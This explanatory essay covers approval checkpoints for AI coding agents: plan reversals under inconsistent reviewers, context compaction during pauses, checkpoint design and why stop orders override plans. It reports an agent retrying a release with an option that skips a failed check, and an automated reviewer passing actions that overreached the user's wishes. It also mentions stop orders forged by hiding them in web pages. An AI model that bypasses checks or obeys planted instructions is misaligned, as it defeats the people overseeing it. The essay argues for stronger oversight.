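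People use approval checkpoints daily in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an agent in plan mode explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor or tell the agent to keep planning. A user who returns to plan mode after each stage of a long task repeats the whole cycle of planning, approval and execution.

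The approver can also be a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program requires the user's approval again, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### How approval can make a plan unstable

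Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new database. It could move one table at a time (plan A) or copy everything overnight (plan B), and the two plans are about equally good. At each checkpoint, the reviewer compares the plans again and has a 70% chance of preferring A, regardless of earlier choices.

Two successive choices differ if the reviewer picks A and then B, or B and then A. The chance of that is

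$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42.$$

Ten checkpoints contain nine pairs of successive choices, so the plan reverses $9\times0.42\approx3.8$ times on average, although nothing about the shop has changed.

A reviewer who approves everything doesn't prevent reversals. If the agent samples a new plan each time and comes up with plan A 70% of the time, it still reverses 3.8 times on average.

Reversals do the most harm when they waste half-finished work. If a reviewer approves a five-stage job one stage at a time, and every switch between plans discards all progress, the agent finishes only when the reviewer chooses the same plan five times in a row. On average, the agent will carry out 16 stages before that happens. This is the worst case, because some work usually carries over from one plan to the other.

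### Whether reviewers repeat their verdicts

The 70% figure is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often models contradict themselves. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small, older OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The answers were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority, and on 28% of the questions the share was above 20%. A reviewer with a share above 20% would cause at least 2.9 reversals, on average, over ten independent checkpoints.

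Some of the variation may come from the order of the answers, which changed between trials. One model tended to favor whichever answer came first. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three other models judge pairs of chatbot conversations three times under identical settings. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. If its verdicts are independent, it would change its verdict 2.3 to 3.5 times on average over ten reviews of the same case, counting changes to and from a tie.

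A reviewer can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical repeat scores 97.3% of the time, but its scores on reasoning tasks had almost no correlation with human ratings. A second model was less consistent but agreed more with people.

These experiments measured judgments of answers, so applying them to plans is an inference. There is even less evidence about people. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't record whether human raters repeat their own verdicts. A team could test its reviewers by resubmitting an old case a few weeks later, with the names and the order of the plans changed.

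### How closely people read what they approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, each covering a single action, but reject 39% of plans. These rates don't show how many of the decisions were right. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and some people may reject a plan just to get it refined.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

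Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 actions from real sessions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

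People approve nearly all prompts about single commands, so these prompts probably cause few reversals, but they also offer little protection. People push back on plans far more often, so plan reviews are more likely both to catch a mistake and to reverse a sound plan.

### Resuming after a pause

A pause for approval can also cause an agent to lose information about what it was doing. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history gets too long, the program replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents in use, found that 9.7% of sessions went through compaction, on average 3.7 times each.

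Waiting for a reviewer can trigger compaction, because Claude Code by default compacts a long conversation that sits idle for about an hour, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An optional setting lets users clear the planning history when they approve a plan.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm it can do to shorten an agent's history partway through a task. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, had a model summarize the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent's success rate fell to 56.7% on average across twelve summarizing models, and to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. An ordinary pause should do less harm, because the test cut the history severely and allowed the agent no more actions than the original run had needed.

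The damage depended on where the agent kept its progress. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters through. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, probably because the agent had already saved much of its work in files. When a summary left something out, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, they tended to stop too early.

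Agents can also struggle when they keep their full history. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through web tasks to add a requirement. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, then completed about 55% of the tasks. Depending on the model, 14 to 22 of 165 tasks would have succeeded without the added information. The interruption made 1 to 5 of these fail, a loss of between 5% and 36%, though some of the failures were probably due to chance. Most of the models also wrote more text on tasks they failed both with and without the interruption, which Zou and colleagues attribute to unproductive replanning.

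### When the revised plan looks worse but works better

A reviewer may reject a good revision because it looks unfamiliar. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared agents' plans for 104 tasks on live websites with plans based on experts' annotations. The agents wrote their plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal planning language. An agent that repeatedly failed at a subgoal could revise its plan once, either by continuing from the last success or by starting again.

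| Share of human steps that the agent's plan matched exactly | Before replanning | After replanning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary language | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| PDDL | 67.7% | 59.0% |

The revised plans were less like the human ones, but the agents completed more subgoals and tasks with them. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the revised plans were easier to carry out because the agents had explored the website first.

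Part of the drop in matches may be an artifact of the instructions, which told an agent that kept its old plan to list only the remaining steps. This could make completed steps look missing. The gain in subgoals is also uncertain, because the model that judged completion agreed with the researchers in only 41 of 50 sampled cases.

The agents in this study replanned after a failure, which gave them new information, so the study doesn't show that replanning at every approval would help an agent. It does suggest that reviewers should judge a revision by its predicted results and supporting evidence, rather than by how closely it resembles the plan they would have written.

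### Testing the timing of checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoint timing. They wrote a program that schedules checks to minimize the total time people spend confirming the work, finding the first error and waiting for the agent to redo everything after it. Then 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game.

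Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, and most said the checks did not disrupt their work.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and preferences, not plan churn. Their simulated agent never proposed a rival plan, so nobody could switch back and forth. They also compared only one checkpoint schedule with a single check at the end. Apparently no one has published an experiment that varies the number of checkpoints and counts the resulting changes of plan. Researchers could run one by giving the same agent and reviewer the same tasks with one, three or ten checkpoints. In half the runs, the reviewer could correct errors but not reopen the plan.

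The case for frequent checkpoints is strong even without that experiment. Suppose a mistake is equally likely in any of ten stages. If people check only at the end, the agent builds an average of 4.5 further stages on top of the mistake. If they check after every second stage, the average falls to half a stage. Frequent checks also let people notice when an agent is drifting from what the user wanted, and keep them informed enough to take over.

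A reviewer can check the agent's work without reopening the plan. For example, they can confirm that the agent has copied a table correctly without reconsidering whether to move the tables one at a time. Checking the work often but reviewing the plan infrequently would keep most of the protection and avoid many of the reversals.

### Designing the checkpoint

A reviewer who sees only the latest proposal can't tell whether it continues the old plan. The approval screen should show the current plan, what the agent has finished, and the proposed changes. For each option, it should also show the estimated time to finish from now and the work that would be lost.

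The agent should not be able to change its record of completed steps. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, describe an agent that revises its remaining steps after each action, up to a limit of 15 steps. A key difficulty was making sure it changed only future steps, for which they relied on careful prompting. Storing completed steps where the planner can't edit them would be safer.

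When reviewers approve a plan, they should also approve the conditions for reopening it. For the online shop, they might agree to reopen the plan if a table fails its tests twice, the expected finish slips past Monday, or the move slows down customers' orders. Otherwise the agent continues with the plan. Nobody can list every problem in advance, so a reviewer should also be able to reopen the plan for other reasons.

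Anyone who reverses an approved plan should have to give a reason that others can check, such as a failed test, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the automated reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A log should record each revision and the name of the person who accepted it, as Anthropic describes for plan mode.

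Checkpoints should fall where the agent can leave the work for a day without harm. In the example, the agent should pause after it has copied and tested a table, not halfway through copying it. Before it pauses, it should write a file recording its decisions, the options it rejected, its next steps and any tentative findings. Some checkpoints belong early in the task, when catching an error saves the most work, and others just before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting the old database.

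If near ties still cause reversals, the program can query a model reviewer more than once. The table gives the results over ten checkpoints for the reviewer that picks plan A 70% of the time, assuming the reviews are independent.

| Rule | Average reversals | Chance of ending on plan A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follow a single review | 3.8 | 70% |
| Follow the majority of three reviews | 3.0 | 78% |
| Follow the majority of eleven reviews | 1.3 | 92% |
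| After the first choice, switch only if three reviews out of three prefer the other plan | 0.6 | 92% |

The last rule works like a switching margin. It ends on the preferred plan as often as a majority vote of eleven reviews does, with fewer reviews and half as many reversals. But repeated reviews can't correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for whichever plan comes first, so the program should also vary the order in which it presents the plans.

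### Why a stop order overrides commitment

All these rules make a plan harder to change, which is useful only when choosing among permitted plans. A stop order withdraws permission to continue, and a safety limit defines what no plan may include. Neither should have to beat the current plan by a margin, wait for a dwell time to end or come with a reason.

In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent tried to release software, an automatic check failed, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. A badly designed commitment could encourage this kind of behavior, because an agent that has to follow its plan unless another plan is clearly better might treat a failed check as one more obstacle.

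One objection is that most stop orders may be false alarms. Suppose 99 out of 100 are, each stop wastes ten minutes, and the hundredth prevents damage that would take 100 hours to repair. Obeying every order wastes about 17 hours, while ignoring them all leads to 100 hours of repairs. An agent that could recognize the real emergency would do better than either. But if it missed the emergency more than about one time in six, it would do worse than an agent that always stops, even if it correctly ignored every false alarm. It would also have to rely on its own judgment when that judgment may be what went wrong.

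With these numbers, obedience is better on average because an unnecessary stop wastes little time. If it wasted two hours, obeying every order would lose 200 hours, and ignoring them all would be better on average. The argument for unconditional obedience therefore depends partly on building systems that can stop with little loss. The argument is strongest where continuing could do irreversible harm, or where the agent's own estimates of harm are unreliable.

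Stopping can also be dangerous. If an agent halts halfway through moving customers' payments, some payments may be lost or charged twice. People should decide in advance what "stop" means at each stage. During a payment transfer, it might mean completing or cancelling the current payment and starting no others. The agent should follow that procedure rather than choose its own, because otherwise it could describe almost any further work as necessary for a safe stop.

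Someone could also forge a stop order, for instance by hiding one in a web page that the agent reads. The agent should accept orders only through a channel that outsiders can't write to. If it can't tell whether an order is genuine, and pausing is safe, it should pause while a person checks. Someone could exploit this to sabotage the system with repeated false stops, but people can deal with that by securing the channel.

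If a safety limit is too strict and blocks useful work, the people responsible for it should change it, and the agent can help by reporting what the limit prevents. In Claude Code, rules that deny an action apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks.

A nervous supervisor could make an agent stop and start all day. The remedy is to make restarting harder than stopping. The agent stops at the first order, keeps its plan and notes, and resumes only after someone has reviewed the reason for the stop.
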